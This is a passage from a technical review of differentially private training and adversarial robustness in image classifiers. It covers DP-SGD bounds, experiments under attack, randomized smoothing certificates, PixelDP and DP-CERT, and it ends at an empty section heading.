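where m is the number of neurons per class and γ the share of the training data that has the feature. The factor Λ is the clipping norm divided by the typical size of an input, so a small Λ means heavy clipping. In their synthetic data, the most common feature has length 4 and appears in 44% of examples, and the rarest has length 0.5 and appears in 11%. By my reckoning of these values the term would be 13 times as large for the rarest feature.

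For an attack of size ζ, they add a second term proportional to

(TC/m + √(Td) · σₙ/m + √d · σ₀) · ζ,

where T is the number of steps, d the length of a patch and σ₀ the spread of the initial weights. (A further factor depends on how one measures the attack.) TC is the furthest that clipped gradients could move the weights if they all pointed the same way. The part with √T comes from the random walk of the noise.

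This bound can rise without the loss rising, because the proof multiplies the length of the weight vector by the size of the attack, and a longer weight vector doesn't always cause more mistakes. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the attack's effect on the output, but it also doubles the correct class's lead over the others.

The noise may not be the largest part of the bound either. In the digit-recognition example with a million weights, each step adds noise of length 5.2 when C is 1. Over 12,000 steps, this noise adds up as a random walk to a length of about 570 times the learning rate, while the clipped gradients could in principle add up to 12,000 times the learning rate. The bound would therefore grow during training even without noise. Xu and Chen prove a lower bound that rises with the noise, but only for the loss without an attack.

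In their synthetic experiment, the loss under PGD rose as the noise increased for some classes and groups. The loss without an attack generally rose too, so part of the increase under PGD may reflect a worse model.

One experiment trained LeNet with ε = 3 on images of digits. Each image was given a border in the background colour and then shrunk back to its original size, which made the digit smaller. A smaller digit was expected to act like a weaker feature.

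| Padding ratio | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% |
| 26% | 97% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 62% | 94% | 20% |
| 75% | 86% | 1% |

A small vision transformer showed the same pattern. As padding increased from 0% to 75%, its accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 20%, while its accuracy without an attack fell only from 93% to 91%.

The random walk could explain this, since the border is constant, like the black corners of ordinary digit images. But Xu and Chen give no results for ordinary models on padded images, and any network might be easier to fool when the digit is small, because the attacker can still change every border pixel. The experiment shows that a private model can become extremely fragile with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that privacy causes the fragility.

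### Pretraining and the number of trained weights

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, so pretraining can help by leaving fewer weights to train. Bu and Zhang trained only the last layer of their robust CIFAR-10 models. They trained every layer of their face classifiers, which were fragile, but the non-private versions were fragile too.

Xu and Chen tried a related idea on LeNet, freezing the smallest 77% of the weights. With ε = 1, this raised accuracy on digits from 95.1% to 96.7%. They didn't attack the models, so it's unclear whether freezing weights makes a model more robust.

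Pretraining helps less when the private data look different from the pretraining data. Xu and Chen pretrained two networks on upright CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. The table shows accuracy without an attack.

| Rotation | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 49% | 37% |

Results on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet may therefore be too optimistic for, say, medical scans, which look nothing like ordinary photographs.

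Private models can also be robust without pretraining. Bu and Zhang trained small convolutional networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits, using settings that earlier researchers had chosen for accuracy.

| Data and attack size | Ordinary | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, no attack | 89.8% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Clothing, 4/255 | 64.5% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Clothing, 8/255 | 47.2% | 54.6% | 60.5% |
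| Digits, no attack | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Digits, 8/255 | 95.3% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| Digits, 16/255 | 82.1% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

In every row with an attack, the private model with less noise did better. Yet on clothing, and on digits under the larger attack, the private model with ε = 8 also beat the ordinary one. This suggests that something else about private training, perhaps clipping, improves robustness, and that noise reduces or cancels the gain. But the private and ordinary runs also used different learning rates. Separating these effects would require a run with clipping and no noise, which Bu and Zhang report only for their simulation with two bell curves.

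### When noise helps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, found a case where gradient noise makes a model more accurate. Their inputs also have two patches, one with a signal that identifies the class and one with random values. Their network's activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output, is almost flat near zero, so a neuron that responds weakly to the signal gets a tiny gradient and hardly learns. Ordinary gradient descent memorizes the random patches of the training examples instead. Added noise can push some neurons past the flat part, after which they learn the signal quickly.

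Shi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 training examples and patches of length 2,000. When the patches had the most random variation, ordinary gradient descent reached 75% accuracy on new examples and noisy gradient descent reached 95%. When the patches had the least variation, both methods were close to 100%.

Differences in the settings explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and Xu and Chen's bounds on the loss, which rise with the noise. Xu and Chen use the standard ReLU activation, which has a slope of 1 for any positive input, so neurons don't need a push to start learning. They also assume features that are strong relative to the noise, and suggest that Shi and colleagues' result applies to data of much higher dimension. Shi and colleagues left out clipping. They also didn't attack their models, so their work provides no direct evidence about adversarial examples.

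*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, DP-SGD with clipping greatly reduced how much the network memorized the random part of each example. This might remove some patterns an attacker could exploit, but it also lowered accuracy on rare examples that lack a clear feature, which a model can only get right by memorizing them.

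Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, approach the question through overfitting. They prove that if training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between training examples and new ones by at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The score can be whether the model withstands an attack on a given example, so a privately trained model can't be much more robust on its training images than on new ones if ε is small. With a negligible δ, the gap is at most 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, but it can reach 46 points at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2. The theorem doesn't determine how robust the model is overall, because a model that fails on every attacked image, whether from the training set or new, has no gap.

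The idea proved useful in adversarial training, where models often become much more robust on training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, Kulynych and colleagues measured a gap of about 30 points, which fell to less than 10 when they added Gaussian noise to the gradients. A small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, also raised robust accuracy on new images to about the level that early stopping achieves, but larger amounts lowered it. These runs had no privacy guarantee because the gradients weren't clipped, but they show that gradient noise alone can make a model harder to fool if overfitting was the problem.

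### Combining privacy with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct way to make a private model robust. The trainer can use the current weights to turn each record into an adversarial example, then clip that example's gradient. The usual privacy accounting still applies because the example depends only on the original record and on weights that are already private. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) replaces each record with exactly one adversarial example. A trainer who makes several examples from one record has to clip their combined gradient or account for each example separately.

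Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, derived limits on how quickly adversarial training with differential privacy converges for a linear classifier. Privacy adds terms to these limits that grow with the number of input dimensions and the variance of the noise, while adversarial training adds terms that depend on the size of the attack relative to the gap between the classes. The two sets of terms mostly add together. Hayes et al. then trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits.

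| Training | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% |
| Private, ε = 3.8 | 96.1% |
| Private and adversarial | 94.4% |

Under attack, the private models' accuracy followed roughly the same curve as the non-private models' accuracy, but was lower. Adversarial training still helped the private models, but slightly less than it helped the non-private ones, and this difference was larger on CIFAR-10.

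Hayes and colleagues also trained thousands of linear digit classifiers. A smaller clipping norm led to sharper minima in the runs without noise, as did a smaller ε in the private runs. They take this as a sign of worse generalization. They argue that clipping keeps the weights small, which makes the adversarial loss curve more sharply as the weights change. But in a linear model, smaller weights also make the output change less with the input, so this sharpness isn't evidence that clipping makes a model easier to fool.

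*DeMem* (2024) is much more pessimistic. It reports that even a little privacy noise during adversarial training sharply lowers accuracy with and without an attack, and calls the combination "not a viable approach". Bu and Zhang's results show that the combination can work when only the last layer needs training. At ε = 2, their adversarially trained model was 90.5% accurate without an attack and 75.6% accurate under attack at 4/255. The private model they had tuned but not adversarially trained was 68.9% accurate under the same attack. Privacy still lowered accuracy, since adversarial training without it reached 93.4% without an attack and 83.1% with one.

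### Conflicts that different settings don't resolve

Step size helps reconcile the early studies with Bu and Zhang. In the early studies, the most fragile digit classifiers had clipping norms of 5 or 10, which made their steps large, while those with a clipping norm of 1 were often close to the ordinary models in robustness. Bu and Zhang's private classifiers were also very fragile when the steps were large.

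It is harder to explain why private training with ε = 2 made a network more robust on clothing but less robust on digits. Overfitting might explain the difference. An ordinary network has more room to overfit on clothing, where it gets about 10% of new images wrong, than on digits, where it gets fewer than 1% wrong. Clipping and noise would then have more overfitting to correct on clothing. This explanation would also fit the benefit of small amounts of noise in adversarial training, but nobody has tested it directly.

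It is also unclear whether clipping itself makes deep networks more robust. Watson and colleagues found that noise without clipping reached the same final accuracy as ordinary SGD, while clipping slowed training after the first few epochs. A model with clipped gradients could therefore look more robust merely because it has trained less. To test this, researchers could train one network with clipping only, noise only, both and neither, tune all four versions to the same ordinary accuracy, and include an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. No such experiment appears to have been published.

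## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction, and what does it share with differential privacy?

A certificate proves that a model is robust to every attack up to a stated size, which testing the model with attacks can never do. Randomized smoothing produces certificates by adding noise to the input at prediction time, after training.

### From noisy votes to a certified radius

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often.

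Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move x to change the label that g returns. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives x + v the same label as x for every change v whose Euclidean length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

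where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count the candidate's votes.
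3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step treats all the other labels as one runner-up, with p_B = 1 − p_A. About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a bound of 0.90 and the radius of 0.64. With only 1,000 votes, the same share gives a bound of about 0.87 and a radius of 0.56. Sampling also caps the radius at about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ for 100,000, even if every vote agrees.

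### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and an attack moves the centre to x + v. In the example, f gives the top label to 90% of the original cloud. The proof gives the smallest share that label could have in the shifted cloud.

The worst possible f gives the other label to the points that are most over-represented in the second cloud compared with the first. For Gaussian noise, that depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of v. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to v, and an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, shows that no other classifier does worse. The top label's share of the second cloud is then

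Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ).

The flat boundary must lie 0.64 from x to leave 90% of the first cloud on the near side. The top label keeps its majority until the attack moves the centre of the cloud to that boundary.

The theorem can't guarantee a radius larger than R without more information about f, because the same classifier fits the observed probabilities and its label changes just beyond R. A real network may withstand larger changes, but proving this would require more information than the votes provide.

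Smoothing also guarantees a limit on how sharply a label's vote share can change with the input, whereas noise during training could only encourage one. Cohen and colleagues note that, according to later work, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. With σ = 0.5, the slope is at most 2 everywhere, no matter how abruptly f's output changes.

### The same prediction through PixelDP

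Lecuyer and colleagues had introduced the method a year earlier. Their defence that treats pixels like the rows of a database is called PixelDP, and its proof rests on differential privacy. If the noise makes f satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for any two images within distance L of each other, then

p_A(x) ≤ e^ε · p_A(x + v) + δ and p_B(x + v) ≤ e^ε · p_B(x) + δ.

The first inequality limits how far the winner can fall, and the second limits how far the runner-up can rise. The winner stays ahead if

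p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

In this condition, δ is an amount of probability that the attack might shift from one label to another. It is not the chance that the certificate is wrong, which comes only from estimating the votes.

With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition holds for ε up to 0.984. For σ = 0.5, the classic Gaussian noise formula, σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, then gives a radius of L = 0.5 × 0.984/2.54 = 0.194. Using the best δ for this method, about 0.07, raises the radius only to 0.195.

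So PixelDP certifies less than a third of the true radius. The table removes one source of slack at a time.

| Calculation | ε | δ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP with the classic noise formula | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Exact privacy of Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Requiring only that the runner-up stays below 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Choosing the best pair (ε, δ) | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

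The classic formula overstates how much noise a given ε and δ require. PixelDP's condition also divides the winner's probability by e^ε, which makes the bound loose when that probability is close to 1. With two labels, it is enough to show that the runner-up's probability stays below 0.5, which holds if 0.1e^ε + δ < 0.5. The choice of δ = 0.05 was also arbitrary. A δ of 0.27 is best for this calculation, though it would be far too large for a privacy guarantee to people whose records are in a database.

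With PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues could add noise after the network's first layer instead of to the pixels, provided they limited how much that layer amplifies a change in the input. They also put the noise in a small separate network that cleans up images before classification, which let them certify a large ImageNet model without retraining it from scratch. One such model was still correct on at least 59% of test images under any attack of Euclidean length below 0.09.

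### How f-differential privacy closes the gap

Cohen and colleagues did not use differential privacy in their proof. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reintroduced it through f-differential privacy, which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* defines with a curve instead of a single pair (ε, δ). For each false-alarm rate α, the curve gives the lowest miss rate that any test for telling two neighbouring inputs apart can achieve.

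For smoothing, the test is to decide from one noisy copy whether it came from x or from x + v. The curve for Gaussian noise is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), with μ = ‖v‖/σ.

This formula also limits how many members of a training set a cautious attacker can identify, but here the size of the attack determines μ.

The base classifier can serve as the test. Let the runner-up label mean "this copy came from x + v". On copies of x, f gives that label 10% of the time, so its false alarm rate is 0.1. On copies of x + v, it misses whenever it still gives the top label. No test with that false alarm rate can miss less often than G_μ(0.1), so the top label's probability at x + v is at least

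Φ(1.28 − ‖v‖/0.5).

This is above one half whenever ‖v‖ is below 0.64, the same threshold as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. PixelDP's bound was loose because of how it summarized privacy, not because it used differential privacy.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets the same result from the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The profile is convenient because privacy accounting software can combine profiles from quite different steps. The paper combines the profiles of noise in training and noise at prediction to guarantee robustness against attackers who alter both the training data and the input.

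Lyu and colleagues use the connection to let a model use more than one noisy copy of an image. The squares of privacy losses from Gaussian noise add up, so two copies with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ give the same certificate as a single copy with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Two copies at a noise level of 0.71 are equivalent to one at 0.5, even if the model uses the first to decide how to make the second. Their model uses the first copy to mask irrelevant parts of the image. Against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, masking lets it add less noise to the second copy. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 percentage points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same accounting to a diffusion model that gradually reconstructs the image from noise.

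### What training on noisy inputs adds

The certificate comes entirely from the noise at prediction time. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds whether or not the network was trained with noise, and even for a classifier that has learned nothing. A network trained on noisy inputs but run only once on each clean image has no certificate.

Training affects the size of the radius through p_A. With σ = 0.5 and two labels, the radii are:

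| Noisy copies with the top label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |

An ordinary network does badly on these noisy copies because it wasn't trained on anything like them. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy fell almost to zero.

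Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the same noise level they used at prediction. Reducing the usual classification loss on noisy images roughly amounts to raising the probability that f labels noisy copies correctly. Certified accuracy fell when the two noise levels differed, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

Adding noise to the inputs, whether in training or at prediction, doesn't make the training records private. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) makes this point about PixelDP. Noise on the training inputs doesn't limit a record's influence on the weights or hide its label. Fresh noise in each epoch also averages out, so over 100 epochs the average of an image's noisy copies differs from the original by only about σ/10 per pixel. Noise at prediction is added after the weights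 are fixed, so it can't hide anything in them, and anyone with a copy of f can run it without the noise.

A developer who wants both guarantees can train f with DP-SGD and then smooth it. Smoothing doesn't use the training data again, so ε stays the same, but the certified radius depends on how well the private model classifies noisy images.

### Cost and limits

More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, using the best of the noise levels they tested for each radius.

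| Radius | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 could raise one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or alter 1,000 colour values by 8 levels each, out of 255.

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Researchers now often use far fewer samples, but certification still takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a baseline of 2,000 passes through the network per image. *RRISE* (2026) reviews methods that use fewer samples on easy images or reuse results from related classifiers, and notes that they still need noisy runs for each new input. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing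 for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the faster methods also rely on a base classifier trained with noise.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a faster check, tuned on unlabelled images. The table shows their ImageNet results for a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Passes per image | Images certified | Guarantee covers |
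|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | Each certified image |
| Cheap check only | 51 | 56.1% | The average over images |
| Cheap check, then smoothing if it fails | 829 | 72.4% | The average over images |

Of the 51 passes, 50 choose the label and one runs the check. On average, an attack changes the label and the check still approves it for at most 5% of images. This average is over images drawn from the same source as the tuning set, so an attacker who picks unusually vulnerable images could succeed more often.

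A certificate also doesn't establish that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it measures the distance to the nearest change of label, and that even an adversarial example can have one. In the smoothing baseline of Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.1% of images were certified but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labeled, so about one certified label in five was wrong. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", and warn that attackers who can see the radii can use them to guide their search.

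That conclusion goes too far for a defender who knows how large an attack can be. If the image received has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker can't have moved it further than that, the original image would have received the same label, whether or not that label is correct. But the attacker can still make the smoothed classifier abstain by moving the image, within that distance, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

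Many real changes to images also aren't small in Euclidean length. A slight rotation, for example, can change many pixels a lot. An attack that changes all d numbers in an image by s has length s√d, so a radius of 0.64 protects a 32 × 32 colour image against such an attack only up to about 3 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale. For a 224 × 224 image, the limit is less than half a level. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this dependence on √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable, which offsets part of the loss.

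### Certified robustness as privacy for the input

PixelDP used the mathematics of privacy to prove robustness. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using a certified radius to protect the person whose data the model is classifying. Suppose a health service recommends insulin to a patient, and an observer who sees the recommendation knows everything in the patient's record except their body mass index. If every input within distance R of the patient's gets the same recommendation, seeing it can't help the observer tell the true value from any other value within R. When the certificate has a failure probability of α, an observer choosing between two such values is right with probability at most 1/2 + α/2, which is 50.5% for α = 0.01.

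In a test on insurance records, an observer tried to work out a person's age from a "high risk" label. Without smoothing, the label narrowed the age to a median range of 23.5 years. Smoothing with σ = 1.0 widened the range to 30.0 years but lowered accuracy from 100% to 84.2%, while σ = 0.1 didn't widen it. The gain is modest because people of many ages receive the same label even without smoothing, so the label already hides the exact age. The guarantee is also weakest for people near the decision boundary, who get a small radius or none, even though a label can reveal the most about them.

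Jin and colleagues also tested model inversion. In this attack, the attacker uses only the labels the model returns to repeatedly adjust an artificial face until it resembles a person in the training data.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

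Smoothing clearly hindered this attack, but the certificates don't explain why. In these tests, the model took a vote over at most 100 noisy copies of each input and always returned a label, without checking whether it could certify the result. The comparison with DP-SGD is also weak evidence about privacy for training records, because ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, far too high for a meaningful guarantee. DP-SGD limits the influence of single records, whereas this attack targets the general appearance of a person who may be in many training photographs.

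Smoothing was less useful against an attacker who trains a copy of the model on its answers to many queries. The copy lost accuracy mainly when the smoothed model did, because copying requires only the overall pattern of labels, not the exact decision boundary near any one input.

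## Does private training earn larger smoothing certificates?

Randomized smoothing can test whether DP-SGD's noise makes a model smoother. Certificates are larger when the base classifier correctly labels more of the noisy copies of an image, which a smoother classifier should do. If gradient noise smoothed the learned function, a DP-SGD model should have large certificates with no other change to its training.

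For a linear classifier, the link between smoothness and certificates is exact. Suppose the classifier gives an image the correct label when w·x is positive, and w·x = m. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel gives a score with mean m and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The share of noisy copies with the correct label is then

p_A = Φ(m/(σ‖w‖)),

so the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), is m/‖w‖. With m = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4, the radius is 0.5 at any noise level. Now suppose DP-SGD's noise builds up in weights that the data leave free, such as those for pixels that are always black. If the build-up has length 3, ‖w‖ rises to 5 and the radius falls to 0.4.

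Deep networks complicate the test because the noisy copies lie far outside the certified radius. A network trained only on clean images could be smooth near an image and still mislabel its noisy copies.

### Plain DP-SGD under smoothing

The final version of *Augment then Smooth*, published in 2024, includes this test. Wu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Every private model had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They also tested their own method, DP-CERT, which in its simplest form is DP-SGD with noisy copies of each training image. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 with smoothing noise of σ = 0.25.

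| Training | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, so an image counts towards these scores only if at least about 85% of its copies get the correct label. Low accuracy on clean images doesn't explain DP-SGD's 3.3% on CIFAR-10, since that model was 89.7% accurate on clean images without smoothing, compared with 87.6% for the model trained with noisy copies.

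The drop from 9.5% to 3.3% isn't good evidence that DP-SGD makes a model less smooth. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that labelled everything "cat" would score 10% at every radius, higher than either model's score. The ordinary network may have been giving almost every noisy image the same label. At σ = 0.5, it certified only 9.7% of images, but their radii averaged roughly 0.9, more than the average for the network trained with noisy copies. A network that almost always predicted one class would be expected to certify about a tenth of the images, with large radii.

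Results at other noise levels are also inconsistent. The next table shows how many percentage points DP-SGD alone added to certified accuracy compared with ordinary training, again at a radius of 0.25.

| Smoothing noise σ | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +4.7 | −2.3 | −6.2 |
| 0.5 | +18.2 | −5.1 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | −7.7 | −3.8 |

Private training can coincide with better certificates, as it did on digits, where the gain was a substantial 18 points. But on clothing, with the same kind of network and the same ε, DP-SGD lowered certified accuracy at every noise level. By contrast, under Bu and Zhang's attacks, private training at ε = 2 helped on clothing and hurt on digits.

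Step size may be part of the explanation. For training with noisy copies, Wu and colleagues report that the best learning rate was 0.5 on digits and 4 on clothing, both with a clipping norm of 0.1. If the plain DP-SGD runs used similar rates and batch sizes, each step was about eight times as large on clothing as on digits. Bu and Zhang found that large steps make private models fragile. Wu and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on clean images, so a DP-SGD model tuned for certificates might have done better.

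Slow learning is a less convincing explanation. Wu and colleagues also tried a form of clipping that gives less weight to images the model has already learned. This slightly raised clean accuracy on all three datasets, but at σ = 0.25 certified accuracy barely changed on digits and fell by 4.2 points on clothing.

### Noisy copies at no extra privacy cost

Adding noisy copies raised the certified accuracy of DP-SGD by 7 to 75 points across the three datasets and three noise levels, but some ways of adding them would weaken the privacy guarantee. *DP-Mix* (2023) notes that this happens when several altered copies of each example are added to the dataset before training, because one person's image then counts as several records. Clipping each copy's gradient separately causes the same problem. With two noisy copies and the original, one image could move the sum of the gradients by three times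 the clipping norm C, so the same privacy would require three times as much noise.

*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) introduced a simple remedy, which is to average the copies' gradients before clipping. In DP-CERT, image i contributes

ḡᵢ = clip[ (1/(K + 1)) · Σⱼ ∇L(θ; xᵢ + zⱼ, yᵢ) ], for j = 0, …, K,

where K is the number of noisy copies, z₀ is zero, and every other zⱼ is fresh Gaussian noise. The clip operation shortens the average to length C if it is longer. However many copies there are, the image contributes one vector of length at most C, so the usual privacy accounting still holds. Smoothing the finished model is post-processing and costs no privacy either.

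*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) supports this argument, as it measured leakage with different numbers of copies and found no clear trend. The noise on the copies may also add some privacy, but Wu and colleagues don't count it. To count it, they would first have to limit the size of each image's pixel values, and the average also includes the original image, which has no added noise.

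The remedy came from efforts to make private models more accurate, not more robust. Ordinary training often replaces each image with one randomly flipped or cropped version. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* found that this made DP-SGD less accurate, but that averaging over several versions of each image improved accuracy. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) shows how the averaging changes training. Without altered copies, more and more images had gradients close to zero as the model learned them, while strongly altered copies kept the gradient lengths closer together. These gradients are with respect to the weights, so they don't show whether the model's output changes smoothly with its input.

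A few noisy copies of each training image are enough to improve certificates. Wu and colleagues used two copies for each digit or clothing image and one for each CIFAR-10 image, and found little improvement beyond two. Replacing the original image with a single noisy copy also worked well, so the gain doesn't depend on computing several gradients per image.

More elaborate training added little. Wu and colleagues tried three additions:

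- SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier.
- Stability training penalizes differences between the model's outputs on an image and on its noisy copies.
- MACER adds a term to the loss that rewards larger certified radii.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv scored 44.3% and the other two methods scored 41.6% and 41.7%, against 41.8% for plain noisy copies. At the two higher noise levels, SmoothAdv scored about 4 points lower than plain noisy copies. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend plain noisy copies for training from scratch, and stability training for pretrained models, which gave slightly higher clean accuracy.

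Adversarial training helped more in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), which derives certificates from differential privacy with respect to the input. The training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points at a threshold of 0.05 and by 10.7 points at 0.10, the two thresholds reported. Clipping and gradient noise may reduce that benefit in private training, but the two papers' methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

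### The missing comparison

The jump in certified accuracy from 9.5% to 41.8% on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that privacy helps certification, because Wu and colleagues' ordinary baseline had no noisy inputs. A full comparison would need four models, with and without DP-SGD and with and without noisy copies. Their table has only three, and the missing one is an ordinary model trained with noisy copies. If that model scored 60%, DP-SGD would have lowered certified accuracy by 18 points, but if it scored 42%, DP-SGD would have made almost no difference.

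Training on noisy copies should help even without DP-SGD, and Cohen and colleagues trained their smoothed classifiers on noisy images for this purpose. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) proves that such training shrinks the set of functions that can fit the training data, which makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less flexible. Based on experiments with random labels, it attributes these effects mainly to the noise in training. Smoothing at prediction contributes less to them but supplies the certificate.

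The table also can't show whether clipping or gradient noise caused the gain on digits, because every private model had both. Comparing datasets can't isolate the cause either, because CIFAR-10 differs from the other two in its network and pretraining as well as its images.

### Measuring smoothness image by image

Wu and colleagues also measured smoothness directly. For each test image, they calculated the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, the largest curvature of the loss, and an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant,

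max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ over nearby images x′,

where h(x) is the output of the second-to-last layer. They searched for the worst x′ with an attack like PGD, so the estimate may miss a steeper direction.

On digits, the ordinary model's gradient lengths had one peak on a logarithmic scale, while DP-SGD's had two. Many images had much smaller gradients than under ordinary training, and others had very large ones. Wu and colleagues think clipping is the likely cause. It shortens the long gradients that hard or unusual images produce during training, so the model may never learn these images properly. Adding noisy copies shifted the distribution towards smaller gradients.

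The two peaks suggest why DP-SGD could make certificates either larger or smaller on average, since the effect would depend on how many images fall in each group. But a small gradient doesn't prove that a model is smooth, because even a steep model has tiny gradients where it is very confident, as the masked models of Boenisch and colleagues did.

Images with larger certified radii tended to have lower values on all three measures. In private models, the local Lipschitz constant was the measure most closely related to the radius. Wu and colleagues grouped images by radius and plotted each group's average. This hides variation within groups, so the constant may predict a single image's radius much less well.

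A lower Lipschitz constant also does not always come with a larger certified radius when training methods are compared. On digits at σ = 0.5, stability training gave clearly lower Lipschitz constants than the other versions of DP-CERT, but almost the same average certified radius (1.248, against 1.246 for plain noisy copies). This may be because the measure ignores the last layer. Doubling every value in h and halving the last layer's weights would double the constant without changing any prediction. Stability training did give the highest accuracy of the four versions against FGSM.

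In the same experiment, ordinary training and plain DP-SGD both left a large group of digits with no certificate. With noisy copies, most digits had a radius above 1.0. The most common radius was about 1.6, the largest that 10,000 copies can certify at this noise level, even when every copy gets the same label.

### Earlier systems with both guarantees

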